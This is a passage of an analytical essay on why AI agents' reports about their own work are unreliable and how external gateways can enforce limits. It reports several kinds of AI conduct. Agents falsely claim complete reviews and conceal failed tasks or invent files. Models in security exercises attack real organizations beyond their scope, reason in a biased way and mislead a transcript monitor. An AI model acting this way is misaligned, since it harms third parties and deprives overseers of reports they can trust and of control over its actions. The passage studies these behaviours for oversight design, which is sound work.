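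Twelve models did each job 20 times, except for three jobs that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, which left 1,140 runs. The scoring was lenient, counting a file as read if the agent's tools had displayed even one line that appeared in no other file. Agents still left at least one file unread in 774 runs, or 67.9%. A separate model then received the list of unread files and classified what the agent had told the user.

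| What the agent did | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | – | 32.4% |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |

The report was misleading in 80.4% of the incomplete runs, with rates ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read something from every file, so users who trusted these claims were more likely to overlook a real problem. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, but they had told the user that the review was incomplete.

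Readers learned very little when a report admitted no gap. Before reading the report, a user should have put the chance that the review was incomplete at 67.9%. If every complete review was reported without an admitted gap, 988 reports admitted none, and 622 of those described incomplete reviews, so the chance fell only to 63%.

If an unread file counts as a breach, the share of breaches reported, *c* × *h*, is 19.6%, the proportion of incomplete runs with an admission. We can't work out either factor from this figure alone, because an agent that notices every gap and admits a fifth of them would produce about the same result as a perfectly honest agent that notices only a fifth. Since neither factor can exceed 1, each must be at least 0.196. They also can't both be above 0.45, because their product would then exceed 0.196.

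*c* may have been high, because an agent normally has its record of the files it opened in front of it when it writes the report. But to notice a missing file, the agent has to compare that record with a list of up to 519 names, which it may not do unprompted. Some false claims also look like misperception. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single flawed proof to check, it sometimes restated the faulty step in corrected form and reported that it had checked every line. The model may have recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it without examining what was on the page.

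A further experiment with six of the models varied whether agents had to delegate parts of the work to helper agents. With delegation, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 in 600 runs, but the share of these that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. As with the newer maintenance agent, there were fewer breaches, but a smaller share of them was reported. Delegation may have lowered *c*, since a lead agent's information about what its helpers have read comes mainly from their reports.

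The results give little support to the idea that agents are least honest about their worst failures. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. But an agent loses much less by admitting to a partial review than by admitting that it deleted a customer's data. The rates also can't be assumed to hold for other work, because the researchers made the jobs demanding after finding that simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior.

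### Agents that received an error message

*c* is easier to judge when an agent has just received an error message. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) made 200 tasks impossible to complete as asked and gave them to agents. By the paper's definition, an agent engages in upward deception if its final report would count as success but the log of its actions would count as failure. The term comes from studies of organizations in which subordinates hide bad news from their superiors.

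The researchers tested 11 models. When they disabled the file-reading tool, the agents answered without mentioning the problem in 62.5% of cases on average, from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the requested file was unreadable but a similarly named one was in the same folder, the agents used the substitute without saying so in 54% of cases. When asked to download a document that did not exist, they failed to report this in 61% of cases, and in 45% they wrote the document themselves and saved it as though they had downloaded it. An invented file counted as honest if the agent gave any hint that it was synthetic. GPT-5 always gave such a hint in the download task, so its dishonesty rate there was 0%.

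Many of these agents appear from their logs to have noticed the failure. One was looking for the dose of a drug, recorded "Dose found: None", and then gave a specific dose. A lack of information cannot explain a false report like this.

Guo and colleagues then told three of the worst-performing models not to guess or simulate results and to report anomalies promptly. Concealment fell from 63.8% to 25.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5 and from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi K2. These reductions seem somewhat larger than the abstract's word "limited" suggests, but a company that receives a false report in at least a quarter of failed tasks still cannot rely on the reports. For the same three models, no longer requiring a fixed answer format, such as a choice from a list, lowered concealment by 23 to 40 percentage points. This may be partly because such formats leave no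 room to say that something went wrong. A compliance line that accepts only "in scope" or "out of scope" could have the same effect on an agent that is unsure.

Instructions helped even less in *Trilemma*, where honesty conflicted with the employee's goal. With an added paragraph asking for honesty, 28 of 100 agents made false claims, compared with 30 without it, and the number that misdirected rose from 34 to 38. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but the contrast is what one would expect if *h* depends on how much the reporter loses by being honest.

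### Training that rewards apparent success

Many people would object to calling any of this deception, because they think training has taught the agents to produce reports that look like success and the agents have no wish to mislead anyone. Guo and colleagues largely agree, arguing that the behavior can arise without any explicit objective to deceive, from a learned habit of giving fluent, complete answers and from error messages that carry no strong penalty.

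Smyth and colleagues describe two ways training could produce such a habit. In the first, graders see a convincing summary but cannot check the work behind it, so "I reviewed all 240 files" gets a better rating than "I reviewed 90", and training reinforces the false claim. In the second, the training tasks are so easy that the model always does what it reports. Training then never separates doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the model's reports diverge from its work only when it is given a long and tedious job. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation.

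In principle, better graders would remove the first problem. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football referee who trusts the linesmen. If an infallible video review checks every call and the referee earns a reward for each correct one, the referee does best by calling what he or she believes, so rewarding truth also rewards honesty. But this works only where someone can establish the truth independently, and a grader who sees only the final message cannot.

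There is also evidence that agents can say false things without planning to. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) had models announce a move in a game before making it. When models broke their announcements, their reasoning did not mention the announcement in 23% to 55% of cases, depending on the model. One model announced that it would catch one fish, then took five after considering only how many the lake could sustain. An agent may be aware of something it does not write down, but these models do not seem to have needed a plan to deceive.

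The objection is therefore probably right about many false reports, and it affects how to classify them. If training reinforced a claim because it impressed graders, its effect on readers explains why the agent makes it, even if the agent never thinks about its current reader. But a claim that was always true in training and becomes false on longer jobs is closer to an error.

The reason for a low *h* doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to accept a particular clean report, because the report multiplies the odds of a breach by 1 − *ch* either way. A habit is also more harmful than random error. It pushes reports toward success, so asking the same agent again, or another agent with similar training, may produce the same false answer.

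The explanation matters more for predicting future reports. An agent with a fixed habit will probably report much the same way in tests as in ordinary use, so the company can estimate *h* from a sample of similar jobs. If the agent adjusts its reports to its reader, *h* may be high when the agent expects a check and low otherwise, which makes test results a poor guide to ordinary use.

It also affects what developers should try to fix. OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI responded by training the model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. Nobody can say how much the training helped without a version that skipped it for comparison.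 It may have taught the models to admit when a task is impossible, but not when they stopped halfway through a possible one.

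## Between error and lying: biased reasoning and recklessness

An inventory of machines would raise the maintenance agent's *c* from 25% to 87.5%, but only if the agent believes the inventory. An agent that has just changed a machine and then finds it listed as production can conclude that it broke its bound, or it can decide that the inventory is out of date. If it dismisses two thirds of the 135 mismatches this way, it notices only the other 45 and its 40 slips, and *c* reaches only 42.5%. In the remaining 90 jobs, the agent certifies compliance despite having the correct information, and it may believe what it writes.

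### Three questions about a witness

In *The Evidential Foundations of Probabilistic Reasoning* (1994), David Schum, who studied how courts and intelligence analysts weigh evidence, separated three attributes of a credible witness. *Observational sensitivity* is whether the witness could make out what happened. *Objectivity* is whether she based her belief on what she observed rather than on what she expected or wanted. *Veracity* is whether she said what she believed. Fricker's account of testimony has only two conditions because her notion of competence covers both observational sensitivity and objectivity.

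The same is true of *c*. The executor either fails to notice an unreported breach or notices it and doesn't report it, so the formula needs no third factor. But a failure of objectivity differs from ordinary error because more information may not correct it. *Biased reasoning* is reading evidence in the way that favors what one is already doing. A biased agent resembles a mistaken one because it doesn't aim to mislead. It also resembles a dishonest one, because it might have reported the truth if the truth had been more convenient.

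An agent is *reckless* when it has reason to doubt something and acts without checking. The agent that deleted PocketOS's production database on an unchecked guess was reckless. A reckless agent may have no false beliefs. It may think that a machine is probably a staging machine, know how to find out, and make the change without checking. It can also be reckless in its report, by writing "in scope" without rereading the log.

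Each of Schum's attributes suggests an experiment, because a false statement should respond to different changes depending on its cause.

| Cause of the false statement | What should change the statement |
|---|---|
| The executor could not observe the fact | Giving it the missing information |
| Biased reasoning | Having someone with no stake in the task read the same evidence |
| Strategic misreporting | Changing who will read the answer |

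These experiments require the model to answer again under altered conditions, so nobody can run them on a finished report. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran versions of all three in 2026, after its models had acted against real organizations during security exercises.

### Anthropic's first explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, describes six runs in which Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional company's network. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. The prompts did not list which systems were in scope, so the limit on where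 the models could operate was implicit.

In July the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they encountered were part of the simulation. On this reading, the false prompt caused an honest mistake. Encouragingly, the internal model, the most recent of the three, stopped its attack when it realized that its target was real.

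The evidence that the models held these beliefs came from their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out between its actions. On September 9, in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, Anthropic withdrew the July reading and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based solely on what they said they believed. It now attributed their behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness, by which it meant a propensity to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. It had also found a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and which it has studied less closely.

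### Supplying the missing information

If Mythos 5 acted only because it thought its surroundings were simulated, it should have stopped once it had good reason to think otherwise. To test this, Anthropic researchers cut the transcript of the run at a chosen action, changed the text the model had just received, and let it continue from there many times.

One of these cuts came just before Mythos 5 committed to its harmful plan. With added signs of a real network, it wrote that the target might be real in 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45%, as before. It dropped the plan reliably only when a line of output stated that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of continuations.

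This result counts against the July explanation, but it doesn't show that Mythos 5 knew it was doing harm. A model that writes "this might be real" may still think a simulation is more likely. The experiment shows more clearly that the model's own stated doubt did not make it stop or check, which is recklessness. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real.

Opus 4.7 had a different false belief. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers asked what the system was, the model gave on average a 47% chance that it belonged to a real company working with the organizers and a 25% chance that it belonged to an unrelated one. A 25% chance of attacking an unrelated company is well worth checking, but in replays of key moments the model questioned ownership or permission only 1.5% of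 the time.

Opus 4.7 was mistaken more about what it was permitted to do than about its situation. In the unedited transcript, it acted on the company's system in 69% of continuations. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

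The internal model's decision to stop was weaker evidence of good judgment than it had seemed in July. When Anthropic reran the model from the moment it recognized the real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns.

Reminders of the scope also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had read was a message restricting it to the systems named in its task. After one turn of its own work following the message, it stopped 55% of the time, and after three turns, 40%. This is a problem for the maintenance agent's company if it states the limit only once, at the start of a job with hundreds of actions.

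All these experiments share some weaknesses. Edited transcripts cannot perfectly reproduce the original conditions. The model also starts from a record that already contains misconduct, so some of what looks like determination may be a tendency to continue the behavior in the record.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found similar behavior after an incident in its own tests, in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it targeted a software maintainer unconnected to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

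In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested what would have stopped the model by editing the summary it writes of its earlier work when the record grows too long. They added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. With about four of them, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked, that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 simulated runs. After the researchers added a section that read "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25.

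### Reading the same evidence without the task

To test for bias directly, Anthropic showed each output that Mythos 5 had received during its run to a fresh instance of the same model, without the preceding context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh instances judged 79% to be real. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labeled about 1% as signs of the real internet, described 72% as part of the simulation, and not addressed the question for the other 27%.

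The comparison is not quite fair to Mythos 5, because it had been told in its prompt that there was no internet access. A reader with good reason to expect a simulation should take a realistic output as a sign of a good simulation. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of a simulation, and each output was twice as likely to come from a real system. After one output the odds would still be 500 to 1, so the model could reasonably keep calling its surroundings simulated. Ten independent outputs would bring the odds to about even. The actual outputs weren't independent, since one elaborate simulation could have produced them all, so the odds should have moved toward "real" more slowly, but they should still have moved.

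Mythos 5's stated view moved the other way. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points, asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and recorded the answers. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88% of answers. By about action 250 the share had fallen to roughly 15%, and after the model's first summary of its earlier work, near action 870, it was close to zero. After a second summary it jumped to about 40%. A summary adds no new evidence about the outside world, so the model's answers must have depended on something besides the evidence.

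The internal model was biased too, though less severely. It stopped to test whether the internet was real and labeled 31% of what it found as signs of a real system, while a fresh instance labeled 66% that way. When researchers replayed this part of the run, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation. When questioned afterwards, it always admitted at least some bias.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was not real, although human programmers who use such assistants have the same file. It also argued circularly that because the exercise must have a solution and no other route seemed to work, this route must be allowed. All 15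 kinds favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a simple lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

Errors that all point one way don't prove a motive, however. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so its models may lean toward judging a situation to be simulated whenever they are unsure, even if they have nothing to gain. The fresh instances of Mythos 5 are evidence that this habit isn't the whole explanation, because they had the same training and mostly judged the outputs to be real. But they lacked the prompt, the long record and the task, so the comparison cannot show which of these produced the bias.

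### Changing who will read the answer

An agent that misreports strategically should answer differently depending on who will read the answer. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 about possible harm in two ways, one of which described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of the private answers and 13% of the others, which suggests that some of the denials were responses to the audience. But it still acknowledged no possible harm in 73% of the private answers, so the audience accounts for only a small part of the denials.

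The wording of a question can also change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to honesty, and Anthropic found that it often did. For example, a promise of privacy may lead the model to speculate as well as to be more candid. Anthropic did not consider the effect large, and it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest or misleading in its reasoning.

Some of the answers contradicted each other. When Mythos 5 said there was some chance of real harm, researchers asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases it retracted the admission and said that its surroundings were certainly simulated, and it stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when asked why it was proceeding, it called this figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% at most. Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict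 each other, at least one cannot honestly report the model's beliefs. A model could also change its mind between answers, but here it had learned nothing new about its surroundings.

Opus 4.7 changed its answers in the opposite direction. When asked whether it was authorized to access the company's system, it said yes in 75% of answers. When researchers then asked who exactly had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's production system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. The second question contained no new facts about the company, so the model could have reached this conclusion before it acted. However, the question was leading, and a model that tends to agree with its questioner might have conceded even if it had been authorized.

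### Looking inside the model

Interpretability methods try to read a model's internal activations, so they don't depend on its answers. Anthropic used two. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph describing what they seem to represent. The template lens measures how closely activations resemble those that usually precede a given word.

In the Mythos 5 transcript, 234 actions came with reasoning that explicitly called the surroundings simulated. For 44 of those actions, or 19%, the autoencoder's description indicated that the surroundings were real. The lens found activity associated with words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions where the model called its surroundings simulated, against 8.2% in comparable text. These results would fit a model with doubts that it did not write down. But autoencoders can produce false descriptions, and the lens scores only single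 words. Some descriptions of the model's answers to questions mentioned "building a justification for continuing", which could simply describe the content of those answers. Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive on their own.

The company most trusts the model's chains of thought and answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them. Yet both depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting this honestly, which the investigation was trying to find out. UK AISI had the same difficulty, and said in August that it could not be certain when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

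The assessments published so far come from the company that trained the model and the institute that ran one of the tests, and the two shared findings as they worked. The Decoder reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has called for independent investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covers a different document and drew only on that document.

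### Whether a sincere belief can be misalignment

Suppose METR concludes that Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation. The incident would then seem to be a mistake if misalignment requires a system to knowingly act against its developer's intent. Google DeepMind uses such a definition in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), but reads "knowingly" broadly enough that some sincere beliefs count as misalignment because training instilled them.

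A good reason for the broad reading is that a model could believe what it says and still cause the same harm as one that lies. If training rewards finished tasks, a model may do well by believing whatever lets it finish. Under a narrow definition, the resulting harm would count as an accident. Järviniemi and colleagues, who had no access to the training data, suspect that training favored models that reach conclusions partly because those conclusions help complete the task.

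Anthropic did have access, and its evidence is mixed. It flagged mild biased reasoning in 1.7% to 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes. The rate did not rise during training, although one would expect it to if training had rewarded such reasoning. The choice of training exercises did seem to matter, however. Anthropic had prepared exercises in which a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. It left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises had a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

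Newer models took severely harmful actions less often in simulated exercises that could be solved only by going out of scope. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. It is hard to say how much of this improvement comes from better judgment, because Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Anthropic models suspect far more often that they are taking an alignment test.

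The broad reading needs a limit, since nearly everything a language model believes comes from training. A model that learned a wrong date from an out-of-date encyclopedia is simply mistaken. One possible test is whether the model would still hold the belief if the belief no longer permitted the action. The model would still believe the wrong date. Mythos 5 might not have kept believing it was in a simulation, given how fresh instances interpreted the same outputs, but Anthropic's experiments didn't isolate this.

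### Acting on a report whose cause is unknown

A false "stayed in scope" report from the maintenance agent looks the same whether the agent was mistaken, biased or lying, but the cause affects how the company can improve the reports. Better information helps a mistaken agent, but a biased one may explain it away. Penalties for false reports may deter a liar, but they have less effect on an agent that believes its own report, and may even give it another reason to believe it complied.

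Biased reasoning may respond better to a change in the agent's incentives. When Anthropic told the internal model that it could end a task that had become impossible, without penalty and with a valid justification, the model did so every time within four turns of finding its original target gone. In the original run, without that option, it looked for other targets. The maintenance agent might likewise explain away fewer warnings if it were allowed to close a job by reporting "I could not confirm which machine this was."

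The company could also give the evidence to a reader with no stake in the job, provided the agent's account doesn't sway that reader. One of Anthropic's monitors, a separate model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the chain of thought led it to conclude that everything was simulated. It flagged about 50% when the chain of thought was removed. But removing the agent's account doesn't always help. The same monitor caught the internal model's incident mainly because that model had noticed the harm and written it down, and would probably have missed it otherwise.

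## How external enforcement takes the executor out of the assumptions

The company could rely on a gateway that checks the address in each command against a list of production machines, rather than keep trying to improve the maintenance agent's reports. The gateway never receives the agent's reasons, so it refuses a command to a production machine whether the agent mistook the machine for staging or targeted it knowingly.

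Two identical commands sent in the same situation get the same verdict, whatever the agent believed when it sent them. This illustrates premise 4 of the argument.

Suppose the gateway misses 1 in 100 forbidden changes. The agent still attempts a breach in 200 of its 10,000 jobs, but the gateway stops 198 and lets 2 through. Even if all 200 attempts were deliberate, only 2 would get through, provided the agent did not search for the commands that the gateway misses. If the agent instead policed itself, noticing 90% of its breaches and reporting 90% of those, 38 would stay hidden, and the ones it reported would already have happened.

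If *m* is the share of attempted breaches that the gateway misses, a breach takes effect in *b* × *m* of all jobs, which here is 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.02%. This share doesn't depend on *c* or *h*, but it does depend on *b*, so an agent that attempted five times as many breaches would get 10 through instead of 2. The company no longer needs the agent to notice or admit its breaches, but unless *m* is zero, it still benefits from an agent that rarely attempts them.

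### Trusted and trustworthy

Security engineers use the word "trusted" to describe a risk, which can mislead outsiders. *What Is Security Engineering?*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on the subject, defines a trusted component as one whose failure can break the security policy, and a trustworthy component as one that won't fail. In Anderson's example, a National Security Agency employee who is seen selling secret keys to a foreign diplomat in an airport toilet is "trusted but not trustworthy".

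Self-certification and external enforcement require the company to trust different things.

| Part | Trusted under self-certification? | Trusted with a gateway? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's knowledge of which machines it changed | Yes | No |
| The agent's reading of the rule | Yes | No |
| The agent's willingness to report | Yes | No |
| The list of production machines | Only if the agent uses it | Yes |
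| The gateway's software | Not present | Yes |
| Network settings that leave the agent no other route | Not present | Yes |
| Staff who can change the list or the gateway | Not present | Yes |

The gateway leaves the company with at least as many parts to trust, but the company can inspect the new ones. An engineer can read a list of machines line by line, whereas nobody can yet tell by reading a large language model whether it will recognize a production address at step 200 of a job.

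### The reference monitor

The classic design for such a gateway comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The usual solution then was to clear every user for the most secret material on the machine, which meant relying on the users to protect it. James P. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, explained why the available operating systems could not protect it instead. Their designers had assumed violations would be accidental, so the controls could limit the effects of errors but could not withstand a user who wrote a program to seize control of the system.

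The study proposed the *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be laid out as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use, with each cell showing any permitted actions, such as "read" or "write". Anderson required the checking mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every attempt, and to be small enough for engineers to analyze and test completely.

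A Honeywell computer of the period shows how the requirements depend on each other. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a reference monitor of sorts. But to read or write data, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended. Anderson's rule is that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must be tamper-proof and fully testable. The exempt software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and testers had repeatedly broken in.

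The size limit matters because testing alone can't show that a large mechanism works. As Anderson pointed out, expert testers who fail to break into a system have learned only that its security is unknown.

The maintenance agent's gateway can fail each requirement in an ordinary way. If the agent can edit the list of production machines, the gateway isn't tamper-proof. If the agent also holds a password for the hosting provider's control panel, some of its actions never reach the gateway. In the PocketOS incident, the destructive command went to the hosting provider, so a gateway that covered only connections to the machines would not have intercepted it.

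### One action from request to verdict

Researchers have since adapted the reference monitor to AI agents. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe its operation in terms of a state *s*, which records everything the policy depends on, such as which files may contain confidential data. When the agent requests an action *t*, the monitor suspends it and works out the state that would result:

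*s*′ = Δ(*s*, *t*).

A policy Π then assigns *s*′ a verdict of Allow or Block. If Π allows it, the action goes ahead and *s*′ becomes the current state. If Π blocks it, the monitor discards *s*′ and sends the agent feedback so that it can try something else. Neither Δ nor Π takes the agent's beliefs or aims as input, which expresses premise 4 formally.

In the paper's main example, an employee asks an agent to remove the sensitive information from one file, combine it with a second file, and send the result to an outside vendor. A classifier puts the chance that the first file is sensitive at 0.9 and the second at 0.2. The company knows from past use that its redaction tool fails one time in ten. The agent redacts, combines and copies the files, then asks permission to send the final version. The monitor has to work out how likely it is that the final version contains sensitive data, either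 because the first file was sensitive and the redaction failed or because the second file was sensitive.

If these events were independent, the chance of a leak would be

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272.

But they may not be independent. The tool might fail on the kind of data that the first file contains, in which case the first route to a leak has a probability of up to 0.1. If the two routes also never coincide, their probabilities add up to 0.3. The monitor uses this worst case. If the company blocks transfers with a leak risk of 30% or more, the monitor blocks this one, whereas the calculation based on independence would have let it through.

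Wrongly assuming that checks fail independently can make the risk look much smaller than it is. Suppose a redaction tool leaves sensitive data in 10% of files, and the agent runs it twice on the same file. Multiplying the failure rates gives a 1% chance that sensitive data survives, but the tool will miss the same names both times, so the chance is still 10%. An honest agent that checks its own work has the same problem if it still holds the mistaken beliefs that caused its errors.

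Solko-Breslin and colleagues intend the monitor to handle both mistakes and attacks. Its verdict on a transfer is the same whether the agent attached the wrong file by mistake or followed instructions that an attacker hid in a document it read. For the guarantee to hold, they assume that the attacker can't bypass the monitor or change the policy, and that the tools' failure rates don't depend on what the attacker does. If someone can phrase a secret so that the redaction tool overlooks it, the figure of one in ten no longer applies.

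### Checks that rely on the party they check

A check can run outside the executor and still depend on information the executor supplies. MITRE, an American nonprofit that maintains a public catalog of software weaknesses, lists a common version of this problem as CWE-602, *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security*. MITRE defines it as a server relying on the client, meaning the user's own software, to carry out a mechanism intended to protect the server. Anyone who can modify the client can then switch off the protection. A January 2026 entry in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes a website plugin that awarded prizes to visitors. The visitor's browser told the server which prize had been won, and the server accepted the answer. By changing one number in the message, a visitor could win the most valuable prize every time.

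Network engineers call a similar difficulty the *lying endpoint* problem. Before a laptop may join an office network, a health check may require it to report whether its antivirus software is running and its updates are installed. The check relies on the laptop's own report, even though it resembles external enforcement because the network can refuse entry. An infected laptop can therefore report that it is healthy and be let in. A laptop whose software has misread its own settings gets in just as easily, although the problem's name suggests deceit.

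The maintenance agent's gateway would have this flaw if the agent itself labeled each command "staging" or "production". Even if the gateway were tamper-proof and checked every command, it would let through every change where the agent had mistaken the machine or chosen the wrong label. To avoid this, the gateway has to get the machine's status from a source the agent doesn't control.

### Why a simple enforcer is easier to trust

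A very simple gateway can check an agent that can run a company's computers, because the gateway's job is much easier. The agent has to find the problem, choose a repair and carry it out, while the gateway only has to compare an address with a list. The less a component has to do, the more plausible it is that engineers have removed every fault from it.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, turned this intuition into a calculation. One of their examples is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that all of it was correct, so the system was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired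 and far simpler.

Experiments have shown that it is unsafe to assume that two complex systems fail independently. Some demands are harder than others, so a demand that makes one system fail is more likely to make the other fail too. If each system fails once in 1,000 demands, both can therefore fail together more often than once in a million.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by making a different kind of claim about the simple system. They estimate the chance that it has any fault that could ever cause a critical failure. If it has none, they call it perfect. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the chance that the complex system fails on a given demand, and *p*<sub>B</sub> the chance that the simple system is imperfect. Then

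chance that both fail on a demand ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>.

Both systems can fail only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complex one does. Whether the simple system is perfect depends on its design, which is the same on every demand, so knowing this doesn't help predict whether the complex system will fail on a particular demand. The probability that both fail is therefore, at worst, the probability that the complex system fails multiplied by the probability that the simple one is imperfect.

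This result treats both probabilities as known. In practice assessors have to estimate them, and they may worry about a mistake that affects both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what counts as dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for the chance of such a shared failure, which gives

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>,

where the capital letters stand for the assessors' estimates in the absence of a shared failure. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for the complex system and 10⁻² for the simple one. The result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands, and half of that comes from *C*. Improving both systems to 10⁻⁴ would shrink the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. Beyond a certain point, then, the company gains more from making sure that the agent and the gateway don't share an inventory with the same errors than from improving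 either one.

Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar bound for a complex system with a simple monitor, which is closer to the maintenance agent's case. Suppose the agent attempts a breach in 2% of jobs and there is a 1% chance that the gateway has a flaw. Leaving shared failures aside, the chance of a breach in a given job is at most 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.02%. This equals the earlier figure for a gateway that misses 1 in 100 attempts, but that gateway lets through about 2 breaches in every 10,000 jobs, while this one will most likely let through none. If this one is flawed, however, it may let through all 200 attempted breaches.

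The multiplication is also valid only if the agent's attempts are unrelated to the gateway's flaws, which is reasonable to assume for honest mistakes. An agent that probed the gateway, found a flaw and used it in every job would break this assumption. The bound would then rise from 0.02% of jobs to 1%, the chance that there is a flaw to find, but it still would not depend on the agent's honesty.

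### What enforcement costs

A gateway that blocks forbidden changes will also block some permitted ones. If it wrongly stops 1% of the 9,800 jobs in which the agent attempts no breach, it interrupts 98 legitimate jobs while stopping 198 breaches, so a third of its interventions are mistakes. With the newer agent, which attempts only 32 breaches, it would stop about 32 of them and 100 legitimate jobs, so three quarters of its interventions would be mistakes. As the agent improves, the gateway seems more of a nuisance and its operators are more tempted to loosen it.

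False alarms can also be dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 whose pilots were struggling to recover from a series of stalls in May 1997. A monitor on board treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign that one of the aircraft's data links had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays for a while when they most needed them. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers had chosen a poor sign of the fault they wanted to detect.

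Trying to avoid false alarms has its own risks. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent monitor could detect low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them counted as healthy even though its commands were not reaching the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to prevent false alarms, but their design let the executor's apparent health override the independent check.

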